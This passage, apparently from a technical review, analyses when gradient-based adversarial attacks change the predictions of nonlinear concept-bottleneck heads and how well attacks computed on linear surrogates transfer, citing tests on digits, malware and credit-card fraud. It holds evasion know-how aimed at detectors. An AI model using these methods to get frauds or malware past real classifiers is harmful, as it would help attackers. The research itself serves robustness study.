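The abstract combines one model's norm with an accuracy that comes from a different model, or from no model in the table, so a reader can't assume that a number elsewhere in the paper describes a single, well-defined test. The problems with the table therefore remove a reason to trust the transfer rates without seeing the experiments. They don't prove that the rates are wrong, since the table concerns only linear heads.

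Sridhar reports success rates of over 85% and 73%, which can fairly be cited if the citation adds that the paper does not describe the tests. The rates make it plausible that some attacks transfer, which is a good reason to measure the effect properly. They cannot be used as the probability that an attack will fool a particular MLP, and the difference between them is not evidence that transfer gets harder when the encoder changes. They also do not support Sridhar's claim that the linear analysis gives a "conservative" lower bound on the size of attacks on nonlinear heads, because a success rate is not a bound on distance.

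A proper test would be fairly easy to run. A researcher could keep the encoder fixed, train a linear head and several nonlinear heads on the same 312 concepts, and try the linear head's attacks on each nonlinear head at several attack sizes. Random changes of the same sizes would provide the baseline.

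## When does a step along a nonlinear head's own gradient change its prediction?

A local-gradient attack puts the nonlinear head's slopes at the starting point into the linear formula. A step twice as long as the formula gives is certain to make the target class score higher than the original class if the slopes change slowly enough along it.

### How wrong the linear estimate can be

The condition for success depends on three numbers:

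- m₀ is the starting margin, so |m₀| is how far the target's score trails the original class's.
- ‖∇m‖ is the length of the margin's gradient. It is the rate at which the margin first rises if the attacker moves in the direction of the gradient.
- H is the curvature bound. Between two concept vectors a distance r apart, the gradient can change by at most H × r. A linear head has H = 0.

The linear formula puts the boundary at a distance of d = |m₀| / ‖∇m‖. On a nonlinear head, the slope starts at ‖∇m‖ and can fall by at most H for each unit of distance, so after a distance s it is still at least ‖∇m‖ − Hs. Adding up the slopes along the way gives

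margin after a step of length s ≥ m₀ + ‖∇m‖ s − (H/2) s²

The first two terms are the linear prediction, and the last is the largest error Taylor's theorem allows. Ferreira and Svaiter (2012) prove this bound for general smooth functions in *Kantorovich's Theorem on Newton's Method*. *Adversarial LassoNet* (2026) uses it to bound the error of a linear attack on a model's loss.

Sridhar also argues from Taylor's theorem that the error is of order ‖δ‖² and therefore small when δ is much shorter than 1, but this leaves out H. At the norm of 0.46 that Sridhar reports for the undefended model, the error could be as large as 0.11 × H, which might be negligible or exceed the whole margin, depending on the head.

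### Why doubling the step works

Suppose the attacker takes a step of length 2d. The average slope over this step is at least ‖∇m‖ − Hd, the lowest possible slope at the halfway point. The margin therefore rises by at least

2d × (‖∇m‖ − Hd) = 2|m₀| × (1 − q), where q = H|m₀| / ‖∇m‖²

The target overtakes the original class if the rise is more than |m₀|, which is certain when q is below 1/2.

The number q is the most the gradient can change over the linear distance d, divided by the gradient's length. Multiplying all the head's scores by ten doesn't change q, because it also multiplies the margin, gradient and curvature by ten.

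A small margin helps the attacker because the step is short, so the slope changes little along it. Low curvature helps because the slope changes slowly. A steep gradient both shortens the step and makes any given change in slope matter less, so doubling the gradient cuts q to a quarter.

If q is 1/2 or more, the doubled step may still work, since H describes the worst case and the head may curve less along the actual path. A white-box attacker can try the step and check the prediction. The condition is more useful for identifying in advance which inputs are certain to be vulnerable.

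As with a linear head, a targeted attack must make the target class outscore every other class, not only the one originally predicted, and the step must keep every concept between 0 and 1.

### Random networks

Several proofs about networks with random weights use the same argument. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) studies networks with n inputs, on input vectors of length √n. The output and the gradient are both typically around 1 in size, while the curvature is at most around 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors. So q is also around 1/√n, and one gradient step is very likely to flip the sign of the output when n is large. For 312 inputs, 1/√n is about 0.06, although the constants and logarithms in the proof could make q considerably larger.

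In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved a similar result for random convolutional networks. They bound the size of the output and take a step twice as long as a linear model would need to cancel an output of that size. They then show that the gradient changes by at most a third of its length along the way, which is small enough for the step to flip the output. The result holds with probability at least 95% when the network is large enough.

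These theorems make it plausible that a gradient step often changes the prediction of a head with many concepts. But they apply to untrained networks, and training can make a head much more curved in the directions that matter.

### How much overshoot a curved head needs

Take the earlier hawk at (0.9, 0.2, 0.6), with a margin of −0.9 against the crane and a gradient of (−2, 1, 2), which has length 3. Now let the head curve downwards, so that after a step of length s along the gradient the margin is

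−0.9 + 3s − (H/2)s²

The linear distance is still 0.3, but with H = 2 the margin after a step of 0.3 is −0.09, so the head still predicts hawk. The margin reaches zero at s = 0.338, so the attacker has to overshoot the linear distance by about 13%. The 2% overshoot that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues add in DeepFool would not be enough after a single step.

Here q is 0.1 × H, or 0.2, so the doubled step must change the prediction. It leads to (0.5, 0.4, 1.0), where the crane is ahead by 0.54. It also raises "long tail" to exactly 1, so any longer step in this direction would leave the permitted range.

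At H = 5, the margin just reaches zero at s = 0.6 and then falls again. Above H = 5, no step of any length in this direction changes the prediction. At H = 6, for example, the margin peaks at −0.15.

More overshoot is not always better. If the attacker multiplies the linear step by k, success is certain only when q is below 2(k − 1)/k²:

| Step as a multiple of the linear distance | Success is certain if q is below | Largest H in the example |
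|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| 1.1 | 0.17 | 1.7 |
| 1.5 | 0.44 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 4.4 |

Doubling the step changes the prediction for the widest range of heads. A longer step can cross the boundary and then cross back. With H = 4.5, the doubled step puts the crane ahead by 0.09, but the tripled step puts the hawk back ahead by about 0.02 (ignoring the limit on the tail). An attacker who wants a small change should therefore start near the linear distance and lengthen the step gradually, checking the prediction each time.

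### Is the linear distance a lower bound?

If the linear analysis gave "conservative lower bounds" for nonlinear heads, as Sridhar claims, a defender could rely on the linear distance because no smaller attack would succeed.

A head that curves upwards is a counterexample. Let the margin along the gradient be

−0.9 + 3s + s²

The starting margin and gradient are the same as before, so the linear distance is again 0.3. But the margin now reaches zero at s = 0.275, so a change of length 0.28 fools the head, even though 0.3 was supposed to be a lower bound.

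The mistake could come from assuming that the linear approximation is correct at the boundary. *Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018) uses this assumption to derive |m₀| / ‖∇m‖ as a lower bound for nonlinear models. The paper presents the result as a heuristic and notes that it is exact for linear models.

A true lower bound has to allow for curvature in the attacker's favour. Moosavi-Dezfooli and Fawzi, who had developed DeepFool with Frossard, gave one in a later paper (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*). They approximate the model's loss by a quadratic function. In terms of the margin, their bound is

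smallest change ≥ (‖∇m‖ / H) × (√(1 + 2q) − 1)

For the hawk with H = 2, this gives 0.275, which is exactly the distance at which the upward-curving head changes its prediction. The smallest successful change is therefore between 0.275 and 0.338 for any head with the same margin and gradient and a curvature bound of 2.

The same theorem includes an upper bound, which comes from moving in the direction u where the function curves upwards most strongly. It has the same form, with |∇m · u| in place of ‖∇m‖ and the curvature along u in place of H. If the cosine of the angle between u and the gradient is 0.43 and the curvature along u is 2, the upper bound for the hawk is 0.50. If the cosine is 0.90, it is 0.30. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured these average cosines on an image classifier, 0.43 before they trained it further on adversarial examples and 0.90 after. When u and the gradient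 point the same way, the two bounds are equal and lower than the linear distance, so the linear estimate is too high.

The attacker's choice of function also matters. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues work with the loss, which curves even when the head is linear. For a two-class linear head with a margin of −3 and a gradient of length 3, the boundary is exactly 1 away. Applying the linear formula to the usual logarithmic loss instead of the margin gives an estimated distance of about 4.5, because the loss is nearly flat where the model is confident. They warn that small gradients can create a false sense of robustness in this way.

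In practice, the linear estimate may be too low more often than too high. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) compared it with the distance to boundary points the researchers had found. The estimate was generally too low, except for inputs very close to the boundary. It is therefore a reasonable rough guide for networks like the ones tested, but a defender can't use it to rule out an attack smaller than the estimate.

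### Evidence that curvature matters

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also compared one-step and many-step attacks on a ResNet-18 that classifies small photographs. An attack could change each pixel by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. They tested the network before and after further training on adversarial examples, which made its loss much less curved.

| Attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
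|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| 7 gradient steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| 20 gradient steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

Before the extra training, a single step left 38.0% of the predictions correct, while 20 steps left almost none. Afterwards, the network was harder to fool, and its accuracy under the two attacks differed by only about 4 percentage points.

This is expected from the Taylor argument, since one step is enough when the slopes hardly change. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of curvature, because the extra training also moved the boundaries further from the photographs. The experiment also attacked pixels, and the curvature of a small head in concept space could be quite different.

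### Calculating the curvature of a head

For some heads, H can be calculated from the weights. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, derived curvature bounds for networks with smooth activation functions, the nonlinear functions that hidden units apply to their weighted sums. A looser version for a head with one hidden layer is easy to state. Each hidden unit adds at most the product of three numbers to H:

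- the squared length of its incoming weights
- the size of the difference between its outgoing weights to the two classes
- the largest second derivative of the activation function, which is 0.25 for softplus (a smooth curve that resembles a ramp) and about 0.77 for tanh

A softplus unit whose incoming weights have length 2 and whose outgoing weights differ by 1 therefore adds at most 1 to H. This bound grows with the square of the incoming weights' length, so a head with large weights can quickly exceed the limit up to which the doubled step is certain to work.

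Singla and Feizi used their bounds to search for the nearest point on the decision boundary of networks that classify handwritten digits. They could prove they had found it in 44.17% of cases for two-layer networks, 22.59% for three layers and 19.53% for four. They note that the bounds can become very large for deep networks unless training keeps the curvature low. Most heads in CBMs are shallow, so the calculation may be more useful for them than for a whole image classifier.

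### A head that defeats the gradient

Suppose a class requires exactly one of two concepts to be present, a rule that logicians call "exclusive or" (XOR). If the concepts have independent probabilities a and b, the probability that exactly one is present is a + b − 2ab. Subtracting 0.5 gives a simple margin function:

m(a, b) = a + b − 2ab − 0.5

This margin is positive when one concept is above 0.5 and the other is below it. At (0, 0), both concepts are absent and the margin is −0.5. The gradient there is (1, 1), so the attack raises both concepts equally. Setting b = a gives

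m(a, a) = −2(a − 0.5)²

Along the gradient, the margin rises to zero at (0.5, 0.5) and then falls, so no step in that direction can change the prediction, but raising either concept alone to just above 0.5 does. The gradient step raises both concepts as if their effects added up, and the term −2ab cancels the gain.

This head's curvature bound and squared gradient length are both 2, so q = 2 × 0.5 / 2 = 1/2. The doubled step leads to (0.5, 0.5), where the classes tie. The limit of 1/2 is therefore the best possible, since a guarantee that included q = 1/2 would be false for this head.

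A small difference between the concepts is enough to break the tie. At (0.1, 0), q is about 0.488, and the doubled step leads to (0.59, 0.39), where the margin is about +0.02. The attack therefore barely succeeds.

### Repeating the linear step

An attacker can also repeat the linear step, recomputing the slopes each time, as DeepFool does. On the downward-curving hawk head with H = 2, the first step has length 0.3 and leaves a margin of −0.09. The slope has fallen from 3 to 2.4, so the second step has length 0.09/2.4 = 0.0375, which brings the total to 0.3375. Multiplying the total by 1.02 gives 0.344, which is now past the boundary at 0.338. In experiments on image classifiers, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps.

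They point out that for two classes the loop is a form of Newton's method, a standard way of solving equations by repeated linear approximation. The theory of Newton's method contains the same limit on q. Ferreira and Svaiter prove a version of Kantorovich's theorem, which guarantees that the method converges to a solution if a certain quantity is small enough. Along the line of the gradient, the condition is that q is at most 1/2. The theorem also guarantees a solution within

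(‖∇m‖ / H) × (1 − √(1 − 2q))

which gives 0.338 for the hawk with H = 2. The remaining distance at least halves with each step, and when q is strictly below 1/2 it eventually shrinks much faster. *A condition number analysis of an algorithm for solving a system* (2007) calls a starting point "fast" when this quantity is at most 1/4, as it is for the hawk.

On the XOR head, the loop never changes the prediction. Starting from (0, 0), it moves to (0.25, 0.25), then (0.375, 0.375), then (0.4375, 0.4375). Each step covers half the remaining distance to (0.5, 0.5), where the classes tie, so the loop approaches that point but never passes it. The final multiplication by 1.02 doesn't change the prediction either, because the head still predicts the original class just beyond (0.5, 0.5).

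Polyak and Tremba (2017), in *Solving underdetermined nonlinear equations by Newton-like method*, analysed the method for problems with more unknowns than equations, like the attacker's. Their guarantees require the gradient's length to stay above some positive minimum throughout the region. The XOR head does not meet this requirement because its gradient is zero at (0.5, 0.5).

They also propose shortening the step when the curvature is high. When a curvature bound is known, one of their methods shortens the step whenever q at the current point is above 1. On the hawk head with H = 6, the ordinary loop overshoots the peak on its second step, then jumps back by about 1.01. The shortened second step stops at the peak, but the attack still fails because the margin never becomes positive in this direction. On the XOR head, the method changes nothing because q stays at 1/2 all along the diagonal.

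Even when the loop succeeds, it may not find the smallest attack. From (0.1, 0) on the XOR head, three steps lead almost to the boundary, at about (0.50, 0.26). The total change has length 0.48, but raising only the first concept to 0.5 would take a change of 0.4. Croce and Hein explain that nothing in DeepFool keeps it close to the starting point. Their own attack takes one step from the current point and another from the original input, then uses a weighted average of the results.

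For the XOR head, a random nudge before the first step would usually let the loop leave its starting point. Trying each concept separately would also work, and would find the smallest change.

### Heads built from ReLU units

Many MLPs use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero when their weighted sum is negative and pass the sum on unchanged when it is positive. The head is linear as long as no unit switches between these two states, so the linear step is exact if the attack reaches the boundary before any unit switches.

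When a unit switches, the slope jumps. Suppose the hawk's margin rises at a rate of 3, and a unit switches at s = 0.2:

- If the slope falls to 1, the margin reaches zero at s = 0.5. The linear step of 0.3 fails, but the doubled step of 0.6 works.
- If the slope falls to zero or below, no longer step works unless another unit switches later.
- If the slope rises to 5, the margin reaches zero at s = 0.26. The linear distance is again too high to be a lower bound.

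An attacker can calculate where the first switch will happen. For a unit in the first hidden layer, the distance to its switch is the size of its current weighted sum divided by the rate at which the step moves that sum towards zero. The same calculation works for deeper layers up to the first switch, because the head is linear until then. If the first switch lies beyond the end of the planned step, the attack will affect the head exactly as the linear formula predicts.

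A ReLU head has no finite curvature bound because its slope jumps, and Singla and Feizi note that their result for smooth activation functions does not cover it. A lemma by Bubeck and colleagues can be used instead, which limits the error of a gradient step by how much the gradient changes, whether gradually or in jumps. The doubled step therefore works if, everywhere within that step's length of the starting point, the gradient differs from its starting value by less than half its starting length.

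The combined effect of the units that switch therefore matters more than their number. In a narrow head, one switch can determine whether the step changes the prediction. In a wide head, many units may switch while each changes the slope only slightly, so the head behaves almost like a smooth one. Bubeck and colleagues prove that a single gradient step also works on random ReLU networks if the hidden layer is sufficiently wider than the input but not exponentially wide.

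The curvature at a single point can be misleading. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that the scores of a ReLU network have zero curvature at almost every point, but are linear only in a small region around each one. They therefore measure how much the gradient changes between points a set distance apart. For an attack on a CBM, a sensible distance would be the length of the planned step.

### Trees and rules

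A decision tree's output is constant between thresholds, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the thresholds. Using the linear formula would mean dividing by zero, and DeepFool, which requires a differentiable classifier, can't take its first step. The same is true of logical rules that first round each concept to "present" or "absent".

Such a head can still be easy to attack. Each path through a tree to the target class requires certain concepts to fall within set ranges, such as "curved beak" below 0.5 and "long tail" above 0.3. The smallest change that leads down this path moves each out-of-range concept just past its nearest limit and leaves the others alone. An attacker who knows the tree can calculate this change for every path to the target and pick the smallest. An attacker who wants to use a gradient has to get it from a different model.

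## How well do attacks on a separately trained linear model carry over?

An attacker who can't compute a nonlinear head's gradient, because the head is secret or is a decision tree, can train a linear head on similar data and attack that instead. The success of this surrogate attack depends equally on how large a change the attacker can make and how similar the two models' gradients are. In one set of tests, attacks on the same linear model made a neural network misclassify 14%, 59% or almost all of the images, depending only on the size of the change allowed.

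### How misalignment lengthens the attack

Suppose the attacker moves a distance ε along the surrogate's gradient, and let θ be the angle between this gradient and the nonlinear head's own gradient at the starting point. The head's margin then starts to rise at a rate of ‖∇m‖ cos θ instead of ‖∇m‖. Taylor's theorem allows the same error in every direction, so

margin after the attack ≥ m₀ + ε‖∇m‖ cos θ − (H/2)ε²

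The target class is therefore certain to overtake the original class if

ε‖∇m‖ cos θ − (H/2)ε² > |m₀|

The gradient alignment, cos θ, is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If it is negative, the attack at first makes the head more confident in the original class.

For the hawk at (0.9, 0.2, 0.6), the margin is −0.9 and the gradient is (−2, 1, 2), which has length 3. Without curvature, the attacker must move 0.3 / cos θ, so an alignment (cos θ) of 0.5 doubles the distance to 0.6. A surrogate that relies only on the beak has an alignment of 2/3, so its attack must lower "curved beak" by 0.45. A surrogate that relies only on the stripes has an alignment of 1/3, so its attack would have to raise "striped wings" by 0.9. This is impossible because that concept starts at 0.2 and can't go above 1.

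Curvature makes misalignment more costly. If H = 2, the beak-only attack is certain to work only after a change of 0.68, not 0.45. In general, a step length that satisfies the condition exists only if

cos²θ > 2q, where q = H|m₀| / ‖∇m‖² as before

q has to be below 1/2 when alignment is perfect and below 1/8 when alignment is 0.5. Halving the alignment therefore doubles the distance, but the maximum curvature at which the attack is sure to work falls to a quarter. For the hawk, the largest tolerable H falls from 5 to 1.25.

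The surrogate can also give the wrong distance to the decision boundary. If the surrogate's boundary is 0.2 away and the nonlinear head's is 0.3 away, the smallest attack on the surrogate fails on the head even if its direction is exactly right. A larger step in the same direction fixes this error completely but only partly makes up for a wrong direction.

Some of the tests below use the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every input by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. These attacks therefore depend only on the signs of the surrogate's gradient. If all three signs are right for the hawk, changing each concept by ε raises the margin by (2 + 1 + 2)ε, so ε = 0.18 is enough. If the sign for stripes is wrong, the margin rises by only (2 − 1 + 2)ε, and the attacker needs ε = 0.3.

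### Testing the condition on handwritten digits

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived the same condition without the curvature term and tested it on many pairs of models. They use three measures:

- The size of the target model's gradient limits how much any small attack can achieve.
- Gradient alignment is the fraction of that maximum that a surrogate attack achieves, if the target model is close to linear.
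- The variability of the surrogate's loss is how much the loss at a given point changes when the surrogate learns from a different sample of training data.

They warn against comparing gradient sizes between different types of model. Rescaling a head's scores changes the size of its gradient but doesn't make the head any easier to fool.

Their main experiment used images of the digits 8 and 9, each with 784 pixels between 0 and 1. The linear models were a support vector machine (SVM), logistic regression and a ridge classifier, which differ mainly in the loss they minimise. The nonlinear targets were SVMs with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which allows curved boundaries; neural networks with two hidden layers of 50 ReLUs; and random forests, which combine the votes of 30 decision trees.

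Demontis and colleagues trained a simpler and a more complex version of each model. For all but the forests, they made the simpler version by regularising more strongly, which usually means penalising large weights more heavily. All the targets misclassified 1–3% of normal images. They trained each target on 5,900 images and each surrogate on a different 5,900, and the attacker never queried the target.

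The table shows the share of images that each target misclassified after attacks of Euclidean length 2. Spread evenly, a change of this size alters each pixel by about 0.07. Ranges cover the two versions of each target.

| Attack computed on | Kernel SVMs | Neural networks | Random forests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, weakly regularised | 6% | 12% | 49% |
| Linear SVM, strongly regularised | 50–53% | 59–68% | 56–57% |
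| Logistic regression, weakly regularised | 9–10% | 18–19% | 50–51% |
| Logistic regression, strongly regularised | 20–25% | 35–43% | 53% |
| Ridge, weakly regularised | 4% | 8% | 47–49% |
| Ridge, strongly regularised | 11–15% | 23–26% | 51–52% |
| The target itself | 66–81% | 73–90% | – |

Attacks computed on the best linear surrogate caused about three quarters as many errors in the neural networks as direct attacks did, while those computed on the worst caused about a tenth as many. With such a wide range, knowing only that an attack came from a linear model is little help in predicting whether it will transfer.

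The size of the attack mattered as much. Attacks of length 1 computed on the strongly regularised SVM made the neural networks misclassify only 13–14% of images, but attacks of length 5 made them misclassify almost 100%.

### Why simple surrogates did better

A weakly regularised model can fit accidental features of its training images that a model trained on other images won't fit. Demontis and colleagues found that two weakly regularised linear SVMs trained on different images had an average gradient alignment of 0.14, although such models misclassified only 3% of normal images. Two strongly regularised SVMs had an alignment of 0.88.

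The strongly regularised SVM also had an alignment of 0.79 with the strongly regularised neural network, a nonlinear model. This was much higher than the alignment between one weakly regularised SVM and another.

A rough calculation suggests that little of the remaining misalignment came from the difference between linear and nonlinear models. If each gradient is a direction common to all models plus independent noise from the training data, the alignment between two types of model should be the geometric mean of each type's alignment with a second copy of itself. Those self-alignments were 0.88 for the strongly regularised SVM and 0.80 for the strongly regularised network, which gives 0.84, close to the measured 0.79. The calculation is less accurate for the strongly regularised ridge classifier, giving 0.61 when the measured value was 0.44. The ridge classifier seems to have learned a somewhat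 different direction, rather than only a noisier version of the shared one.

The alignment condition also predicts how much longer a poor surrogate's attacks need to be. The weakly regularised SVM had an alignment of 0.32 with the strongly regularised network, compared with 0.79 for the strongly regularised SVM. Without curvature, the weakly regularised SVM's attacks should therefore need to be 0.79 / 0.32 ≈ 2.5 times as long. The network misclassified 59% of images after attacks of length 2 from the strongly regularised SVM, and 60% after attacks of length 5 from the weakly regularised one. The same comparison gives similar results for the other neural network and the kernel SVMs. If curvature had mattered much over these distances, the longer attacks would probably have done worse than the condition predicts.

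Across all pairs of models with gradients, alignment correlated at 0.91 with the damage a surrogate attack did relative to a direct attack of length 1. Alignment is also easy to measure because it doesn't require running an attack. Someone with access to a CBM's nonlinear head could compute its alignment with a linear head on a few hundred concept vectors and get a good idea of whether attacks would transfer.

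A simple surrogate also needs little training data. When the strongly regularised SVM was trained on only a fifth of its images, its attacks of length 2 made the neural networks misclassify 55–63% of images, compared with 59–68% when it was trained on the full set.

### Switching features on

Demontis and colleagues also tested their measures on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps that includes about 5,000 malicious ones. They described each app by 5,000 yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests a certain permission. The attacker could add up to 30 features to a malicious app but could not remove any, so that the app would keep working. This is closer than changing pixels to an interface that only turns concepts on or off.

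When the attacker added 30 features chosen with the strongly regularised linear SVM, the neural networks missed 84–90% of the malicious apps and the kernel SVMs missed 64–67%. With 10 added features, the neural networks missed 46–51% and the kernel SVMs missed 24–29%.

Attacks from the weakly regularised ridge classifier failed against the neural networks and kernel SVMs. Even with 30 added features, the neural networks missed 9–11% of the malicious apps, compared with an error rate of 5–11% without any attack. The kernel SVMs missed 3%, compared with an error rate of 5–8% without any attack. The ridge classifier's alignment with the neural networks was 0.05–0.11, compared with 0.47–0.51 for the strongly regularised SVM.

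On the digits, attacks of length 1 computed on any of the linear models made random forests misclassify 43–54% of images. But on DREBIN, random forests missed at most 11% of the malicious apps, even after the attacker had added 30 features.

Demontis and colleagues inspected the trees to find out why. In one tree for the digits, a node split on whether a pixel was above 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The attack on the digits changed almost every pixel a little, so it was likely to cross such a threshold on every path through a tree. The attack on the apps changed only a few features, and most trees did not use them.

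An error rate near 50% on the digits may therefore have little to do with the linear model. With two classes of similar size, a forest that classified every disturbed image as an 8 would be wrong about half the time, whatever the direction of the disturbance. A CBM head built from trees would be this fragile only if its thresholds were very close to typical concept values. If it were trained on concept labels of 0 and 1 and its thresholds were at 0.5, small changes to concept values near 0 or 1 would have no effect.

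### Going past the surrogate's boundary

Demontis and colleagues fixed the size of the attack and made the surrogate as confident as possible in the wrong class, rather than using the smallest attack that fools it. They say it is widely acknowledged that these high-confidence attacks transfer better.

The alignment condition explains why. The smallest attack stops just past the surrogate's boundary, so it fails if the nonlinear head's boundary is even slightly farther in that direction. Suppose the beak-only surrogate's boundary is at a change of 0.3 and the nonlinear head's is at 0.45. The smallest attack on the surrogate then fails against the nonlinear head, but an attack of 0.6 works unless the nonlinear head curves too much.

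The formulas for linear heads in CBMs give the smallest attack, usually with a very small overshoot. This attack is useful for measuring the linear head's robustness, but it is a poor way to fool a different head. If the smallest attack changes the concepts by a total distance of 0.3, an attacker who is allowed a distance of 1 has little reason to stop there, unless a smaller change is harder to notice or the other head's decision boundary curves so much that a longer step would cross back over it.

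Using the smallest attacks can also distort comparisons between surrogates. For one digit in Demontis and colleagues' paper, the smallest successful attack had length 0.45 on the weakly regularised linear SVM and 1.7 on the strongly regularised one. The second attack would probably do better on another model partly because it is almost four times as long. A fair comparison of the attacks' directions would use the same length for both.

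*Adversarial Perturbation Intensity Achieving Chosen Intra-Technique Transferability Level for Logistic Regression* (2018) studies attacks from one logistic regression to another trained on different data. It shows that multiplying all the attacks by the same number may not improve transfer. Instead, it uses the statistical uncertainty in the surrogate's weights to construct attacks with a chosen probability of success. This calculation is for a logistic regression target, so it does not account for a nonlinear head.

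### Decision trees and a neural network in 2016

Attacks on neural networks were much less successful in an older experiment on handwritten digits. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) trained several models, each of a different type, to recognise all ten digits, then tested the attacks made for each model on the others.

A decision tree misclassified 87.42% of the images made to fool logistic regression, a linear SVM misclassified 91.43%, and an ensemble of five voting models misclassified 44.14%. The neural network was the hardest to fool, misclassifying between 0.82% and 38.27% of the images, depending on which model they were made for. Images made for logistic regression fooled every other type of target more often than images made for the neural network did, but they fooled the neural network itself less often.

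The low end of that range may partly reflect smaller attacks. Papernot and colleagues tried to make all the attacks similar in size but could not do so for the decision tree. Images made to fool the tree were changed by 1.05% on average, compared with 11.5% for those made to fool the neural network, logistic regression or the SVM.

Small attacks don't explain the network's resistance to logistic regression. That attack changed each pixel by up to 0.25, which allows a Euclidean length of up to 7. In the experiment by Demontis and colleagues, attacks of length 5 from strongly regularised logistic regression made the neural networks misclassify 95–99% of images. The two experiments differ in several ways that could account for this:

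- Papernot and colleagues used a convolutional network, while the later experiment used small fully connected ones.
- Their models had to distinguish ten digits, not two.
- Their attack used only the signs of the gradient.

The MLP heads in CBMs are more like the small networks, which is a reason to expect better transfer than in the 2016 experiment. But neither experiment tested a network on concepts.

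Papernot and colleagues also attacked commercial services, but the results aren't clear evidence about nonlinear models. After 800 queries, they trained a logistic regression, and attacks computed on it made Amazon's classifier misclassify 96.19% of images. They found that Amazon was also using logistic regression, so this attack carried over from one linear model to another. Google's classifier misclassified 88.94%, but Google had not disclosed what kind of model it was.

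In these attacks, the surrogate learned from the labels that the target gave to chosen inputs. A linear model can imitate a nonlinear one only to a limited extent. In tests on the researchers' own models, logistic regression trained this way agreed with a neural network on 65–69% of test images, with a decision tree on 34–42%, and with another logistic regression on 72–84%.

### Recent tests on tables of data

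Concept vectors are more like table rows than images, because each entry has its own meaning and there are usually at most a few hundred entries. Four papers from 2025 and 2026 tested how well attacks transfer between models on tabular data, and two of them used a linear surrogate.

*Foe for Fraud* (Fok, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether FGSM attacks computed on a logistic regression to make frauds look legitimate also fool a random forest. The data were 284,807 credit card transactions, of which 492 were fraudulent. Each transaction had 30 features, 28 of them anonymised combinations of the original data. Of 36 attacks that fooled the logistic regression, 34 also fooled the forest, a transfer rate of 94%.

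The attacks were large, changing every feature by 2.2, for a total Euclidean length of about 12. In the example that Fok and colleagues show, this reversed the sign of many of the anonymised features but changed the amount paid only from 19.73 to 17.53. A single step size has very different effects on features with different scales, though this is less of a problem for concepts that all lie between 0 and 1.

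Strangely, the share of frauds that the logistic regression caught fell from 92% to 56% as the attack's step grew to 2.2, then stayed at 56% for larger steps. On a linear model, a longer step should always lower the fraud score further, so a large enough step should hide every fraud. Rounding may explain this. When the model is almost certain that a transaction is fraudulent, the computer may round the gradient of the loss to zero, and FGSM then leaves the transaction unchanged. In that case, the 36 successful attacks would come from the frauds that the linear model was least sure about, which may also have been easier to hide from the forest.

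*Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) tests targets that are much further from linear, namely large language models that classify network traffic. It compares attacks computed on logistic regression, a small neural network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Over eight combinations of language model and dataset, the average success rate was 50.5% for attacks computed on logistic regression and 50.1% for those computed on XGBoost.

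The ranking of the surrogates varied between datasets. On one, logistic regression reached 56.6%, while the other two surrogates reached about 48%. On another, logistic regression reached 34.3%, between XGBoost at 28.7% and the neural network at 39.6%. The linear surrogate was therefore no worse than the others on average, even though the targets were highly nonlinear. This fits the results on digits, where noise in the surrogate mattered more than whether it was linear.

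In a test on malware, *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) uses a neural network as the surrogate and a random forest as the target. It compares FGSM, which takes one step, with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time. With the smallest attacks, FGSM fooled the forest 18.9% of the time and PGD 16.0%. According to the paper, PGD did worse because its repeated steps adapt too closely to the surrogate's boundary. A linear surrogate avoids this problem because its margin has the same gradient everywhere, so recomputing the gradient gives the same result.

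Transfer can also vary a lot between datasets and models. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) tests networks pretrained on many tables, which can classify the rows of a new table from examples. It found that most older types of model were good surrogates for attacking these networks, but success rates varied widely.

### How the measurement changes the rate

The results above use different denominators. Fok and colleagues counted only the 36 attacks that had already fooled the surrogate, of which 34 succeeded (94%). The logistic regression originally caught about 92 of the roughly 100 frauds in the test set, and dividing the 34 successes by all 92 attempts would give about 37%. The 94% is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 81% to 99%.

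Demontis and colleagues counted the target's errors on all the attacked images, so the 59% error rate for the strongly regularised network is not a transfer rate in the sense of Q/P. A direct attack of the same length on a linear SVM of the same type as the surrogate succeeded on 79% of images. If the surrogate was equally vulnerable, between 38% and 59% of all images fooled both models, which gives a transfer rate between 48% and 75%.

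*Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* divides the success rate on the target by the success rate on the surrogate. This ratio looks like Q/P but can be higher, because some attacks that fool the target may not have fooled the surrogate.

The success rate also depends on which inputs are attacked. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, showed that some images are much better starting points than others. Attacking only birds near the boundary between two species will give a higher success rate than attacking every bird. Removing inputs that the target already misclassified can also change the rate, though it would make little difference for the frauds, because the forest originally missed only about five of them. If all five were among the 36, removing them would leave 29 successes in 31 attempts,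 which is still 94%.

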